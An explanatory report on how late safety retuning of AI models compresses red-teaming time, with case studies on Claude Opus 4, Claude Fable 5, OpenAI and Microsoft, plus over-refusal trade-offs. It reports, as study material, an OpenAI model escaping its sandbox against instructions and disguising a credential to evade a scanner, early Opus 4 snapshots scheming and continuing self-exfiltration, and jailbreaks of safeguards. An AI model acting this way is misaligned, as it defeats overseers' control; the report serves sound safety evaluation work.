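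Sun and Dredze found that the base model's score on judging whether one sentence follows from another stayed flat throughout pretraining, but later checkpoints did better on this task after fine-tuning. For tasks like this, the benefit of further pretraining levelled off after about 424,000 steps. Fine-tuned models were also very sensitive to the wording of test prompts, and more pretraining reduced this sensitivity. Sun and Dredze ran no safety tests, but if refusals are similar, an early checkpoint's refusal rate could depend more on the test's wording than the final model's does.

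In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested TinyLlama, a small open model, after 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens of pretraining. They trained each checkpoint on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe answers, then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. Checkpoints with more pretraining lost their safety faster at first, then more slowly. This suggests that safety training may be harder to undo on an early checkpoint than on the final model. But a separate model scored the overall safety of the answers, so the experiment doesn't show how often each checkpoint refused harmful or harmless requests.

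Lu, Tang and Cavallaro, whose work on pretraining imprints appears earlier, measured refusals after the same SFT and DPO at several points in pretraining, but they compared copies that had ended on different text, not successive checkpoints. No published study appears to apply one safety recipe to successive checkpoints and compare both harmful compliance and over-refusal.

Researchers can run such a study on fully open models, because they can download the checkpoints and the post-training data. They could take five checkpoints of an OLMo model, from the middle of pretraining to the final base model, and give each the same SFT, DPO and RL with the same safety data. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) found that harmfulness varied among five models fine-tuned in much the same way, so they should repeat each run. Five runs per checkpoint would produce 25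 assistants.

To know which safety work carries over, developers would need to measure error rates and jailbreak resistance after every stage, not only after SFT. In *Safety Pretraining*, all the models resisted attacks well immediately after safety tuning, but some lost much of that resistance after further training on harmless mathematics problems. Models with safety data in their pretraining lost very little.

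The researchers could then use the earlier formulas to calculate each assistant's separation, d′, and refusal threshold, c. If only c differed between a late checkpoint and the final base model, a new data mix might restore the old balance. If d′ differed too, moving the threshold could not restore both error rates. If neither differed by more than it varied between repeated runs, the researchers would have little reason to retune refusals.

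## How does late retuning shorten red-teaming?

Red-teaming results are most useful when they come from the released version. If a team has to retune refusals, jailbreak resistance and tone on the final base model, that version doesn't exist until the tuning stops. If the release date is fixed, each extra round of tuning leaves less time to red-team it.

### An invented calendar

Large developers don't publish day-by-day schedules, so the calendar here is invented. Suppose a company plans to release an assistant 60 days after its final base model is ready. Each round of tuning takes 10 days. In that time the team changes the training data or the rewards, trains a new snapshot, grades tens of thousands of test answers and decides what to change next. The team needs four rounds:

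| Days | Tuning | What red-teamers can attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | Round 1 | Assistants built on earlier checkpoints |
| 11–20 | Round 2 | Snapshot from round 1 |
| 21–30 | Round 3 | Snapshot from round 2 |
| 31–40 | Round 4 | Snapshot from round 3 |
| 41–60 | None | The version planned for release |

The red-teamers get 20 days with a stable model. A fifth round of tuning would add only a quarter to the work but halve their time to 10 days, and a sixth would leave them no time.

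The team also needs some of the 20 days to act on what the testers find. If the testers find a serious weakness on day 45, the team can retrain the model by day 55 and has five days to test the result. If they find one after day 50, the team can't finish another round of retraining before the release, so it has to delay, release the model with the weakness, or cover the weakness with something quicker, such as a new system prompt.

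Testing during the first 40 days is still useful, but each fix makes earlier findings partly out of date. Suppose each round of tuning stops 15% of the attacks that worked on the snapshot before it:

| Snapshot the testers attacked | Later rounds of tuning | Successful attacks that still work at release |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 3 | 61% |
| Round 2 | 2 | 72% |
| Round 3 | 1 | 85% |
| Round 4 | 0 | 100% |

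The testers have to try their attacks again to learn which ones still work. A program can quickly resend a single prompt, but repeating a long conversation is slow because a person has to adapt to each answer.

Results from failed attacks also go out of date when the model changes, and a team is less likely to rerun those attacks than successful ones. If 10,000 attacks failed on the round 2 snapshot and a later change makes 0.5% of them succeed, the model has 50 new weaknesses. A regression test built only from attacks that succeeded before would miss all 50.

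To find out what a malicious user could do with a model, developers often test a "helpful-only" version trained without the usual refusals. Changing the refusal threshold on the public version should hardly affect those results. Late retuning mainly invalidates tests of refusals, jailbreaks, and the assistant's behavior over long conversations.

### What early snapshots of Claude Opus 4 revealed

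Anthropic published an unusually detailed account of a late safety fix in its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4. It tested the model throughout fine-tuning and found that early snapshots were far too willing to obey harmful system prompts. When a system prompt told the model to act as a shopping assistant for the dark web, it ordered fentanyl and stolen identities in a simulated market and searched at length for weapons-grade nuclear material. Early snapshots also complied in almost every case when system prompts asked them to deceive an app's users, for instance by selling them sham medical products.

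While investigating, Anthropic found that it had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset that contained harmful system prompts. It doesn't think this was the only cause, and it needed several changes to training to correct the behaviour. The final model very rarely took such actions. When it did, the attacker had usually also written the beginning of its answers, often on every turn. On the tests with deceptive apps, compliance fell back to the much lower level of earlier Claude models.

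A team that waited for a stable model before testing would have discovered all this in the last weeks, with little time to try several remedies. But the remedies also made some earlier tests out of date. Anthropic had hired Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, to examine an early snapshot. Apollo found that the snapshot schemed and deceived more than any other leading model Apollo had studied, and advised Anthropic not to deploy it, even internally.

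Anthropic believes that the snapshot's obedience to harmful system prompts explains most, but not all, of Apollo's findings. It judged from similar scenarios in its own audits that the final model behaved roughly like other deployed models. That inference is reasonable, but Anthropic has no results from Apollo's tests on the final model, even though those tests produced the most alarming outside result.

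The tests in the card cover different versions of the model:

| Test of Claude Opus 4 | Version tested |
|---|---|
| System prompts that deceive an app's users | Early snapshots and final model |
| Apollo's tests of sabotage and deception | One early snapshot |
| Automated audits | Several snapshots and final model |
| Values expressed in trial use | One intermediate snapshot |
| Testing by Anthropic's staff | Roughly the final form |
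| Dangerous capabilities | Several snapshots and release candidate |

Anthropic could repeat the audits because they were automated. An auditor model followed 207 written instructions, such as to try to jailbreak the model being tested or to give it a chance to evade its safeguards. A judge model then scored each conversation on ten scales, including deception and bizarre behaviour. The final comparison used 414 conversations.

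Repeating a test can be misleading if its earlier results shaped the training. Anthropic used some prompts from these audits in RL to correct problems the audits had found, so the final model could have behaved better in the audits than elsewhere. Anthropic expected little distortion because it used few prompts and the auditor adapts to each answer, but it still added new instructions that approached the same problems from other angles.

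Near the end, Anthropic asked employees to spend at least an hour exploring Opus 4 and the smaller Sonnet 4, and collected over 100 formal reports of problems. None contained a major new concern about alignment. That is mildly reassuring about ordinary use, but an hour is too short for most people to develop a difficult attack.

Anthropic combined the dangerous-capability scores achieved by any snapshot into one report, so it didn't have to decide which snapshot counted, and a lower score on the last one couldn't hide an ability the model had shown earlier. This is a cautious way to estimate what a model can do, but it wouldn't work for refusals, because the worst refusal rates from several snapshots would describe a model that nobody will use.

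Some fixes came too late to have much effect. In tests where Opus 4 was led to believe it had already begun copying itself out of Anthropic's servers, it generally continued. Anthropic found that its ordinary training hardly penalized this, and added targeted training only "very late". The released model still largely behaved this way, and Anthropic relied on its security to prevent any real attempt.

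One of the problems came from the base model. Anthropic's pretraining data included about 150,000 public transcripts from an experiment on AI deception, without the system prompts that explained the fictional setting. Early snapshots sometimes adopted the character of the deceptive AI in those transcripts. Anthropic mostly removed this behaviour by training on the experiment's prompts with answers modelled on how an older Claude behaved, but it could no longer rely on evaluations based on that experiment.

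The missing dataset, by contrast, was a post-training mistake that could have happened on any base model. The Opus 4 case is therefore strong evidence that late fixes leave some tests out of date, but weaker evidence that a new base model makes those fixes necessary.

A developer also has to decide how much to retest after each fix. For Opus 4.1, an incremental update to Opus 4, Anthropic ran only targeted safety tests to check that the risks still matched. A team in its last round of tuning faces a similar choice with less time, and could easily run too few tests because a change meant for one behaviour can affect another.

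### From six months to a few days at OpenAI

The best-known complaint about testing time concerns OpenAI. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that testers had six months with GPT-4 but only days with o3, a new reasoning model, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. The newspaper spoke to eight people familiar with the matter, according to the news summary *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes one current tester calling the shorter schedule "reckless".

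OpenAI had run tests on checkpoints, which are versions of a model still in development. A former technical employee called this bad practice, but OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models.

Both could be right, because an earlier and a later version could behave the same way on 99% of harmful requests and still comply with 2% and 3% of them, respectively. The two would be nearly identical by most measures, yet the later one would give 50% more harmful answers. OpenAI could settle the question for a given model by publishing results from the same refusal and jailbreak tests on both versions.

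The Financial Times also reported that OpenAI had not fully kept a commitment to test fine-tuned versions of its models for misuse. These tests show what someone could get from a model by training it further, for example on biological weapons. They need special datasets and outside experts, and OpenAI had run them only on older, less capable models. This complaint has little to do with refusals, since the fine-tuning is meant to get past them.

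Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, defended the balance between speed and thoroughness, and the company also pointed to efficiency gains from automated testing. A program can send more prompts overnight than a group of people could write in a month, so six months of testing in 2023 and a few days in 2025 aren't directly comparable. But automation helps least with slow work, such as a biologist checking whether a long laboratory plan makes sense.

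The reports are fairly good evidence that testers had much less time, but poor evidence about late retuning. The Decoder attributes the shorter testing time to competition with Meta, Google and xAI, and doesn't mention a new base model or tuning that took longer than planned.

### Who attacked Claude Fable 5, and who attacked a substitute

Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, is a more detailed example of outside testing near a launch. In the model's cyber safeguards, a probe of its activations passes suspicious traffic to a classifier that helps decide whether to block it. Anthropic gave the launch version of these safeguards to the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models.

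The institute's red-teamers needed only a few hours to develop a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about offensive hacking. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it to complete several steps of a malicious task, but couldn't reliably get it to finish a long one. They described these as interim results from a "compressed testing window", and were still testing when the model came out.

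UK AISI also warned against using the time and effort its testing took to compare the safeguards' robustness with that of others, because it had to adapt its methods to long tasks. Anthropic's standard is that the safeguards should withstand several days of continuous attack by leading experts, so testing them properly takes at least several days with the launch version.

Many other testers attacked a substitute, Claude Opus 4.8 with very similar safeguards:

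| Tester | What they attacked | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Fable 5 with launch safeguards | A few hours, then about two days | Worked on single questions, partly on longer tasks |
| Unnamed partner | Fable 5 with launch safeguards | 30 public jailbreaks | No harmful answers to single requests |
| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreaks |
| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts | Two jailbreaks, each for one task |
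| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About ten days, plus earlier work | Jailbreaks for several tasks, none that worked on all |

The unnamed partner's result looks much better than UK AISI's, probably because the partner used jailbreaks that were already public. A quick test with known attacks can make a safeguard look secure even if a skilled person could get past it in an afternoon.

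Using Opus 4.8 let Anthropic collect far more attempts, but the results may not carry over exactly. Anthropic trained a separate probe for Opus 4.8 on the same data, and believes the two sets of safeguards are similar but not identical.

The private bounty on Fable 5 was too small to check this. On Opus 4.8, about one attempt in 50,000 succeeded. At that rate, 2,000 submissions would produce 0.04 successes on average. If Fable 5 had been ten times as easy to jailbreak, there would still have been about a two-in-three chance that the private testers found nothing. These estimates assume that a submission in one contest is comparable to an attempt in the other. Anthropic acknowledges that the short contest and the checks on participants limited the number of attempts.

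Trajectory Labs provides the most direct evidence of how much testing time a late change takes up. It needed five days to adapt an attack developed against an earlier version of the safeguards to the launch version. The adapted attack then got the model to exploit a flaw in the Firefox browser. In the invented calendar, five days would be a quarter of the time with a stable model. A tester with only three days might have reported that the new safeguards had stopped the attack, even though the weakness remained.

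Anthropic's automated red-teamer is much easier to run again after a change. It uses a helpful-only version of Claude Opus 4.7, which can send up to 400 messages and go back to an earlier point if the safeguards block it. This lets it split a task into small pieces, as a real attacker might. The red-teamer completed 5% of a set of short hacking tasks with Fable 5 and 57% with Opus 4.8 under that model's normal safeguards.

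Anthropic used earlier versions of Mythos 5 for much of its capability testing. UK AISI measured the model's hacking skills on early checkpoints. Experts who red-teamed for Anthropic on biological and chemical weapons used an earlier helpful-only version, and Anthropic did not directly compare its performance with the final model's. Anthropic expected the two versions to have broadly similar dangerous abilities, which is plausible because late training on refusals adds little knowledge of biology, but assuming that jailbreak resistance stayed the same is much riskier.

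Even some of Anthropic's published refusal rates are for a version that might have changed slightly after testing. Anthropic tested Fable 5 in the claude.ai app with a "near-final" system prompt, and describes the results as a snapshot from early June.

None of this shows that retuning the model's refusals shortened the testing window. Most of these testers were attacking safeguards outside the model, which Anthropic had set cautiously so that it could launch sooner. The card doesn't explain why UK AISI had so little time. But changing the model's own refusals shortly before launch would create the same problem, because testers would have to adapt their attacks again and results from a substitute would be harder to interpret.

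### Red-teaming during development at Microsoft

Red-teaming can start before the model is stable. Microsoft AI ran fifteen rounds of internal red-teaming on MAI-Thinking-1 during the early, middle and late stages of its development. Safety researchers and outside annotators worked through more than 2,170 scenarios in 25 policy categories. Each scenario gave them a goal, such as obtaining a certain kind of forbidden content, and lasted 5 to 10 turns so that they could keep trying after the first refusal. They recorded how severe each violation was and when it first occurred.

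Microsoft used the findings in training as they arrived. For example, testers kept getting content about self-harm by presenting the request as fiction, sometimes in other languages. Microsoft built a set of such cases, then expanded it and used it in its safety tests and in the data for SFT and RL. In the invented calendar, testers who began this way on day 11 would have 50 days to work instead of 20, and the tuning team could use most of what they found.

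Across the categories that Microsoft considered most urgent to fix, attack success fell by about 22% between the versions tested before the fixes and the final candidate. It gives separate figures for four areas:

| Area | Fall in attack success |
|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | About 44% |
| Hate and fairness | About 43% |
| Child safety | About 30% |
| Mental health | About 20% |

Three of these falls are well above the overall 22%, so either mental health made up most of the attacks, or some areas that Microsoft doesn't list improved less or got worse.

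The 22% improvement is also modest. If half of the attacks worked before the fixes, about 39% would still work afterwards. Microsoft doesn't publish the underlying rates or say whether the testers repeated the same scenarios. If they mainly repeated attacks that had worked before, the figures would overstate the improvement. But Microsoft made the tests broader and harder as the model became more capable, which could have hidden some of the improvement.

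The fifteen rounds averaged about 145 scenarios each, or about six per category if spread evenly over 25 categories. That is enough to discover a weakness but too few to measure whether a fix worked. By the standard formula, Microsoft would need about 320 scenarios on each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 50% to 39%. The rounds are therefore better evidence that Microsoft found recurring weaknesses than that each version was safer than the last.

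The internal testers worked mostly in English and didn't test images or the model's use of tools. Outside red-teamers covered more languages, as well as code and cyber misuse. Microsoft excluded structured tests of dangerous capabilities from this release.

Microsoft's approach makes the last weeks less important because testers can find common attack patterns on early versions and the team can train against them. The version planned for release still needs testing. Microsoft measured attacks on its final candidate but doesn't disclose how many scenarios it used or how many days the testers had.

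### Deadlines, rivals and findings that cause more tuning

Late retuning shortens red-teaming only if the release date stays the same. In the invented calendar, a company that needed a fifth round could postpone the release by 10 days and still give its testers 20 days. Competition makes postponing harder. If a rival's launch led the company to release 10 days early instead, the testers would lose as much time as they would to an extra round of tuning. Whichever the cause, an outsider would learn only that the testers had 10 days.

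To separate the effects of retuning and competition, outsiders would need to know the planned release date, when the final base model was ready, when each snapshot was finished and when testers got access to it. No public source gives all of these dates for a major model, so nobody outside the companies can say how much of the lost time is due to retuning. For OpenAI in 2025, competition is the better-supported explanation because the Financial Times' sources named it.

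Testing can also fall short for more ordinary reasons. UK AISI had to adapt its methods to Fable 5, and the private bug bounty had to vet its participants. For Claude Opus 4, Anthropic skipped one of 40 hacking challenges because of infrastructure and time constraints. The omission is minor, but it shows that even a large developer sometimes runs out of time for planned tests.

Red-teaming can cause late retuning. The testers who found that Opus 4 obeyed harmful system prompts gave Anthropic a reason to retrain it, and the retraining made some of their other results outdated. If they had missed the problem, Anthropic could have stopped tuning sooner and had more time to test a stable model, but that model would have been less safe. A short final testing period can therefore be a sign that earlier testing worked. To judge a developer fairly, outsiders would need to know what it changed in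 the last weeks and which tests it repeated afterwards.

### Which version the European rules cover

City AM noted that when the Financial Times published its report, neither the UK nor the US had binding rules on safety testing, only voluntary commitments from developers. The EU was about to introduce requirements under its AI Act. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), published that July, explains how developers of general-purpose AI can meet them. The Code is voluntary, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Its safety chapter covers models that pose a "systemic risk", meaning they are among the most capable and could do serious damage across society.

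The chapter's glossary addresses the question of versions directly. In general, "model" refers to all the versions that together create the systemic risk, which include:

- the most advanced versions
- versions of those with few or no safety measures
- versions that many people use

Under this definition, a developer couldn't rely only on an early snapshot, because many people will use the released assistant. But the Code also lets "model" mean whichever versions are relevant in context, so a developer could argue that a snapshot from two weeks earlier is close enough.

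The Code also requires qualified independent evaluators to assess the model, unless the developer has already shown that the model is comparably safe or can't find evaluators after reasonable efforts, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator* (2025). The evaluators must have adequate access, including to the version with the fewest safety measures. A developer can give them that version fairly early, since it doesn't depend on the final refusal threshold. But to test refusals, evaluators need the public version, which may not be stable until the last few weeks before release.

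The exemption for comparable models raises the same issue as OpenAI's "nearly identical" checkpoints. The Code calls for comparing one specific model version with another, and it defines similar models as having materially similar capabilities and propensities, among other things. Retuning refusals changes a model's propensities, so a developer that relied on an older assessment would have to show that the change was too small to matter.

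Before releasing a model, developers must also submit a report on its risks, including any external evaluations. They must update the report as the risks change, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. A late fix that noticeably changed how the model handled weapons requests could call for an update. A fix that made the model refuse fewer questions about bleach probably would not, because over-refusal and tone are mostly outside the definition of systemic risk.

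A minimum testing period would solve the problem only if it started after tuning stopped. Otherwise, a developer could give testers 20 days with an early snapshot, retune it for another 20, and meet the requirement even though no one had red-teamed the released version.

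## Can this work be moved out of the last weeks?

Testers would have more time with a stable model if its refusals, jailbreak resistance and tone didn't all have to be finalized in the weights by release day. Developers can move some of that work outside the weights, where they can change it without retraining. They can train the model to be stricter with some users than with others, or release it to a few people first and keep correcting it. They can also start earlier by including safety data in pretraining. None of these measures covers every user, and most make the model worse for some users.

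### Sending risky requests to an older model

Claude Fable 5 is the best-documented case of safeguards outside a model's weights. Its classifiers screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and building frontier AI models, and for distillation, which means training a competing model on Fable 5's answers. In Anthropic's apps, a request that triggers a classifier goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the app notifies the user. The API blocks the request and returns a reason unless the developer has turned on fallback to Opus 4.8.

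Falling back to an older model can reduce late tuning because the older model's refusals are already tuned and tested. In a test of Claude as a coding agent, with no classifiers running, Mythos 5 refused 90.25% of malicious requests and Opus 4.8 refused 95.24%. Mythos 5 was therefore about twice as likely to help an attacker, but it also helped with more of the legitimate requests (99.64%, compared with 94.84% for Opus 4.8). Without classifiers, Anthropic might have had to make Mythos 5 refuse more requests and then test it again. Because the classifiers could send most requests of this kind to Opus 4.8, Anthropic could leave Mythos 5's refusal threshold unchanged. Anthropic doesn't say whether it planned this.

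Work on the classifiers also started early. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview, a model of similar ability, to a small group of cyber defenders in April 2026 and worked on safeguards for a general release until June. It collected harmful exchanges about hacking, altered them to resemble the jailbreaks it was most worried about, and kept adding attacks from automated red-teamers. A classifier that reads only text can be trained on such data before the final model exists. The probe that screens traffic first is harder to prepare in advance because it reads the activations of a specific model.

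Anthropic gave up precision to save time. It tuned the classifiers conservatively so that it could release the model "both safely and quickly", and it let most biology and chemistry requests fall back to the older model. It reports that fallback occurs in under 5% of sessions on average, but a few users could be affected much more often. Suppose 2% of sessions concern biology and all of them trigger a classifier, while 1% of the other sessions trigger one by mistake. The overall rate would be about 3%, but a biologist would get the older model in every session about biology.

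Outside evaluators found a similar concentration. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* collects their results:

| Test | Share of tasks refused or rerouted |
|---|---|
| Agents' Last Exam, long tasks for AI agents | About 35% |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | About 8% |
| Vals AI, biology and cybersecurity questions | Nearly 100% |

Vals AI scored the model twice, first with Opus 4.8 as a fallback for the questions it refused, and then with every refusal counted as a failure. The overall score barely fell, from 75.14% to 74.92%, but the score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18% to 55.56%. A developer who never turned on fallback would get roughly the second set of scores.

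Even with fallback, users lose some quality. On Agents' Last Exam, the pass rate was 22.8% on tasks Fable 5 completed alone and 17.6% on tasks where Opus 4.8 took over. The second group may have been harder, but Opus 4.8 passed only 15.8% of tasks when tested on its own. Anthropic's over-refusal rate of 0.01% for Fable 5 is a poor measure of this loss, because a request that Opus 4.8 answers probably doesn't count as refused.

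Anthropic promised to narrow the classifiers after launch. It has since allowed Opus 5 to search source code for vulnerabilities but chosen a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1.

The new classifiers cover only a few subjects. The model itself must still handle conversations about self-harm and requests for fake bank messages, and avoid overly flattering answers. It must also handle hacking requests from the vetted partners who use Mythos 5, because Anthropic lifts the cyber safeguards for them. The classifiers need their own red-teaming too, which was still under way for Fable 5 at launch.

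### Correcting behaviour with a system prompt

A system prompt can cover subjects that the classifiers don't, and a team can rewrite one in an evening, as OpenAI did when GPT-4o became sycophantic. Anthropic tested its models with no system prompt on the API, and again with the prompt for its claude.ai app:

| Model | Harmless responses, no prompt | Harmless responses, claude.ai | Over-refusal, no prompt | Over-refusal, claude.ai |
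|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.94% | 98.51% | 0.01% | 0.49% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.46% | 98.79% | 0.35% | 0.49% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97.71% | 98.29% | 0.40% | 0.91% |

With the prompt, Fable 5 gave about half as many harmful answers but refused many more acceptable requests, as you would expect from a stricter refusal threshold. This fits Gupta and Tanwisuth's finding that system prompts move the threshold much more than they improve a model's judgement. The prompt also made two different models behave nearly the same. Without it, Opus 4.8 refused far more acceptable requests than Fable 5, but with it, in the app, their rates were identical.

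Whether the prompt is worth using depends on how many sensitive requests are harmful. If one in 50 were, the prompt would prevent about 3 harmful answers and cause about 47 needless refusals per 10,000 sensitive requests. That could be well worth it for questions about weapons but not for questions about medicines. A developer could write stricter instructions for weapons alone, which is roughly what Anthropic did.

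Before the release, Anthropic's policy experts read test conversations and found several problems. Mythos 5 often suggested substitutes for self-harm, such as drawing on the skin with a red marker, although clinicians dispute this advice. It gave users diagnoses they hadn't mentioned. It sometimes agreed that self-harm was an effective way to cope or that it made sense to avoid professional help. Anthropic added instructions to the claude.ai prompt against each of these. In long conversations about suicide and self-harm, Fable 5 behaved appropriately 96% of the time with the prompt and 58% without it. Each figure comes from a small number of conversations, but the gap is too large to be chance.

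The prompt made the substitutes and diagnoses less common and partly corrected the model's tendency to support avoiding help, but it had less effect on the model's tendency to agree that self-harm is a useful way to cope. The effect of a prompt also varies between models. In long conversations about child safety, adding a prompt raised Fable 5's rate of appropriate behavior from 88% to 96% but lowered Sonnet 4.6's from 92% to 85%. A team therefore has to retest its prompt on each new model, though a new prompt takes far less time than a new round of training.

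Anthropic encourages API developers to write comparable safeguards, but a small company with a homework app may never read the advice, and its users would then lack those safeguards. For example, without the claude.ai prompt, which directs people with eating disorders to a working helpline, the model may still recommend one that has closed.

Developers also have to decide whether to show summaries of the model's reasoning. In a small number of child safety tests, these summaries contained sensitive material that the final answer had correctly left out. Anthropic advises developers to limit access to the summaries where children or malicious users may be present. Correcting only the final answer might not remove such material from the summaries.

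Moving a correction into the prompt postpones some of the work. The next model's post-training team inherits the self-harm regressions. If it fixes them in training, it will also have to check whether the old prompt instructions now make the model too cautious.

### A stricter threshold for some users

Classifiers and system prompts usually treat all users of an app alike. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra so that the company can make the model refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk. Dual-use requests are those that could serve either a harmless or a harmful purpose.

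OpenAI's safety overview doesn't explain what makes the model stricter with flagged users. One plausible method is to add an instruction to their prompts. Training would reward the model for refusing a dual-use request when the instruction is present and for helping with the same request when it is absent, which would teach the model to apply two thresholds.

The two-curve model shows why this can be better than a compromise. The earlier formula for the best cut-off assumed that half of all requests were harmful. If the harmful share is p, it becomes

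cut-off = d′/2 − ln(k × p / (1 − p)) / d′

As before, d′ is how well the model separates harmful requests from harmless ones, and k is how many times worse a harmful answer is than a needless refusal. With d′ at 3 and k at 20, two invented groups of users would need very different thresholds:

| Users | Harmful share of requests | Best cut-off | Harmful compliance | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
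| Ordinary | 1% | 2.03 | 16.7% | 2.1% |
| Flagged | 20% | 0.96 | 2.1% | 16.8% |

Applying the stricter cut-off to everyone would give ordinary users eight times as many needless refusals, while applying the looser one to everyone would give flagged users eight times as many harmful answers. The model's judgement is the same in both rows. The company gains by using information about the user that isn't in the request.

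An adjustable threshold could reduce the work in the last weeks because the team would no longer have to find one setting that suits everybody. OpenAI could also flag more or fewer accounts after release without changing the weights. But the model has to learn both behaviours before release, and the team has to measure refusals and jailbreak resistance in each, which could easily add more work than the threshold saves. The safety overview gives no separate error rates for the two settings and no evidence that the feature shortened tuning.

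Anthropic also varies safeguards by user, but it relaxes them for vetted users and doesn't train the model to do this. It planned to give selected biology researchers Fable 5 with the biology and chemistry safeguards removed and the cyber safeguards still in place. Everyone else gets the cautious version until Anthropic has vetted them. This is safer when a harmful answer could be catastrophic, but it restricts honest users who haven't been vetted. With OpenAI's flags, an attacker who opens a new account may face the ordinary threshold until OpenAI flags the account, and a security researcher may face the strict one by mistake.

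Either system has to identify the individual user. If a company builds a chatbot on the API and sends every customer's request through one account, a flag on that account could make the model stricter for thousands of people because of one person. Without a separate identifier for each customer, the model's developer can't target the restriction much more precisely.

### Releasing to a few people first

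A developer can also keep testing after the first release, while only a few people have access. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives the clearest argument for this. It describes an internal model that could work alone for very long periods. OpenAI gave a limited number of staff access under monitoring, and the model did things that the company's existing tests had missed.

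In one case, the model was competing in a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, but the contest's instructions said to submit them on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a flaw in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to keep it from reaching the outside world, and then submitted its work publicly. Earlier models had given up on this step. In another case, a scanner stopped the model from using an access credential, so the model split the credential into two disguised pieces and put them back together when its program ran.

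OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks, and built a monitor that reviews the whole task and can pause it. It then replayed some of the situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It restored limited access, and after several weeks it had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards.

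These failures occurred in autonomous work, not in refusing requests, but they suggest that a longer final testing period is not always the solution. OpenAI had designed the old tests for models that worked over shorter periods, so running them for another month would probably not have revealed a model that kept trying for an hour.

Refusals are well suited to gradual release, because real users ask borderline questions that no test contains. A company could offer a new model to 1% of its users, read a sample of the refusals, and correct the system prompt or the classifiers before releasing it to everyone. But a trial can miss a problem if the company judges it by whether users like the model. OpenAI tried its sycophantic GPT-4o update on a small number of users first, and went ahead partly because they seemed to like it.

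Monitoring also has drawbacks. OpenAI monitors all of Astra's external use that involves tools, and says this takes significant computing power. Its monitor for the long-running model was deliberately cautious at first and interrupted users more than necessary. Anthropic now keeps all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, partly to detect new jailbreaks and find needless blocks. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that the organisation behind the ARC-AGI reasoning tests declined to run its verified evaluation of Fable 5 because it would have had to hand over its private questions. Companies with confidential data may well hesitate for the same reason.

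The first users face most of the risk. OpenAI's first users were its own employees, who could report a problem to the people able to fix it. Members of the public who get a model early may not know that it is unfinished or whom to tell about a problem.

Gradual release also works only if the developer can withdraw the model. Anthropic temporarily suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after their launch. A company that publishes a model's weights can't do this, because it has no control over the copies people have downloaded.

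### Safety data in pretraining

Someone who downloads a model's weights can run it without the developer's classifiers, system prompt, account flags or monitors. The only protection left is what the model learned in training. Post-training provides some of that protection, but anyone with the weights can weaken it by training the model further, sometimes by accident. This is the main reason to put safety into pretraining.

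*Safety Pretraining* tested the idea in April 2025 on models with 1.7 billion parameters. The researchers used AI classifiers to score web pages for harmfulness from 0 to 5. They had another model rewrite moderately harmful pages so that the text explained the dangers or the history. They turned the worst pages into conversations in which an assistant refuses harmful requests, and into short educational texts about why such requests are wrong.

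They also inserted a special tag throughout harmful text so that the model would learn to associate the two. A method called SafeBeam uses this association to generate answers cautiously. At each step, it considers several possible continuations, discards the half most likely to lead to the tag, and keeps the most probable of the rest.

Every model then had the same kind of instruction training, with some safety examples. Finally, the researchers fine-tuned the models on harmless school mathematics. These are the attack success rates:

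| Stage | Ordinary pretraining | Safety pretraining | Safety pretraining with SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 44.1% | 28.8% | 11.6% |
| After safety tuning | 1.6% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| After harmless fine-tuning | 38.8% | 23.0% | 8.3% |

Attack success rates were all close to zero right after safety tuning, so a team retuning refusals in its last weeks would have gained little on this test from safety pretraining. After further training, the safety-pretrained model did better than the others, but attacks still succeeded 23.0% of the time with normal generation. The lowest rate, 8.3%, requires SafeBeam, which anyone who has downloaded the weights can choose not to use.

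The researchers also added the ingredients one at a time and measured attack success after the harmless fine-tuning. Training only on the safest pages made the model easier to attack than training on everything (43.8% against 38.8%), perhaps because it had never learned to recognise harmful material. Adding the rewritten pages lowered the rate to 33.6%, then adding the refusals lowered it to 25.1%, and finally adding the educational texts lowered it to 23.0%. Safety pretraining didn't increase over-refusal on 300 harmless requests about sensitive subjects.

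In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), including some of the same researchers, then tested how early the safety data has to go in. They trained the same kind of model on 600 billion tokens and introduced the rewritten pages and refusals at the start, after 20% of the tokens or after 60%. With normal generation, the base models and instruction-tuned models were safest when the data was introduced after 20% or 60%. After fine-tuning on mathematics, introducing it after 20% worked best. With SafeBeam, introducing it at the start worked best in most tests.

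Models that started early also complied with slightly more harmless requests, and their internal activations separated safe text from harmful text more cleanly. A team can't easily add that separation in the last weeks by moving the threshold. The comparison isn't perfect, since a model that starts earlier also sees more safety data in total. But more data didn't consistently make the models safer, so timing seems to matter as well.

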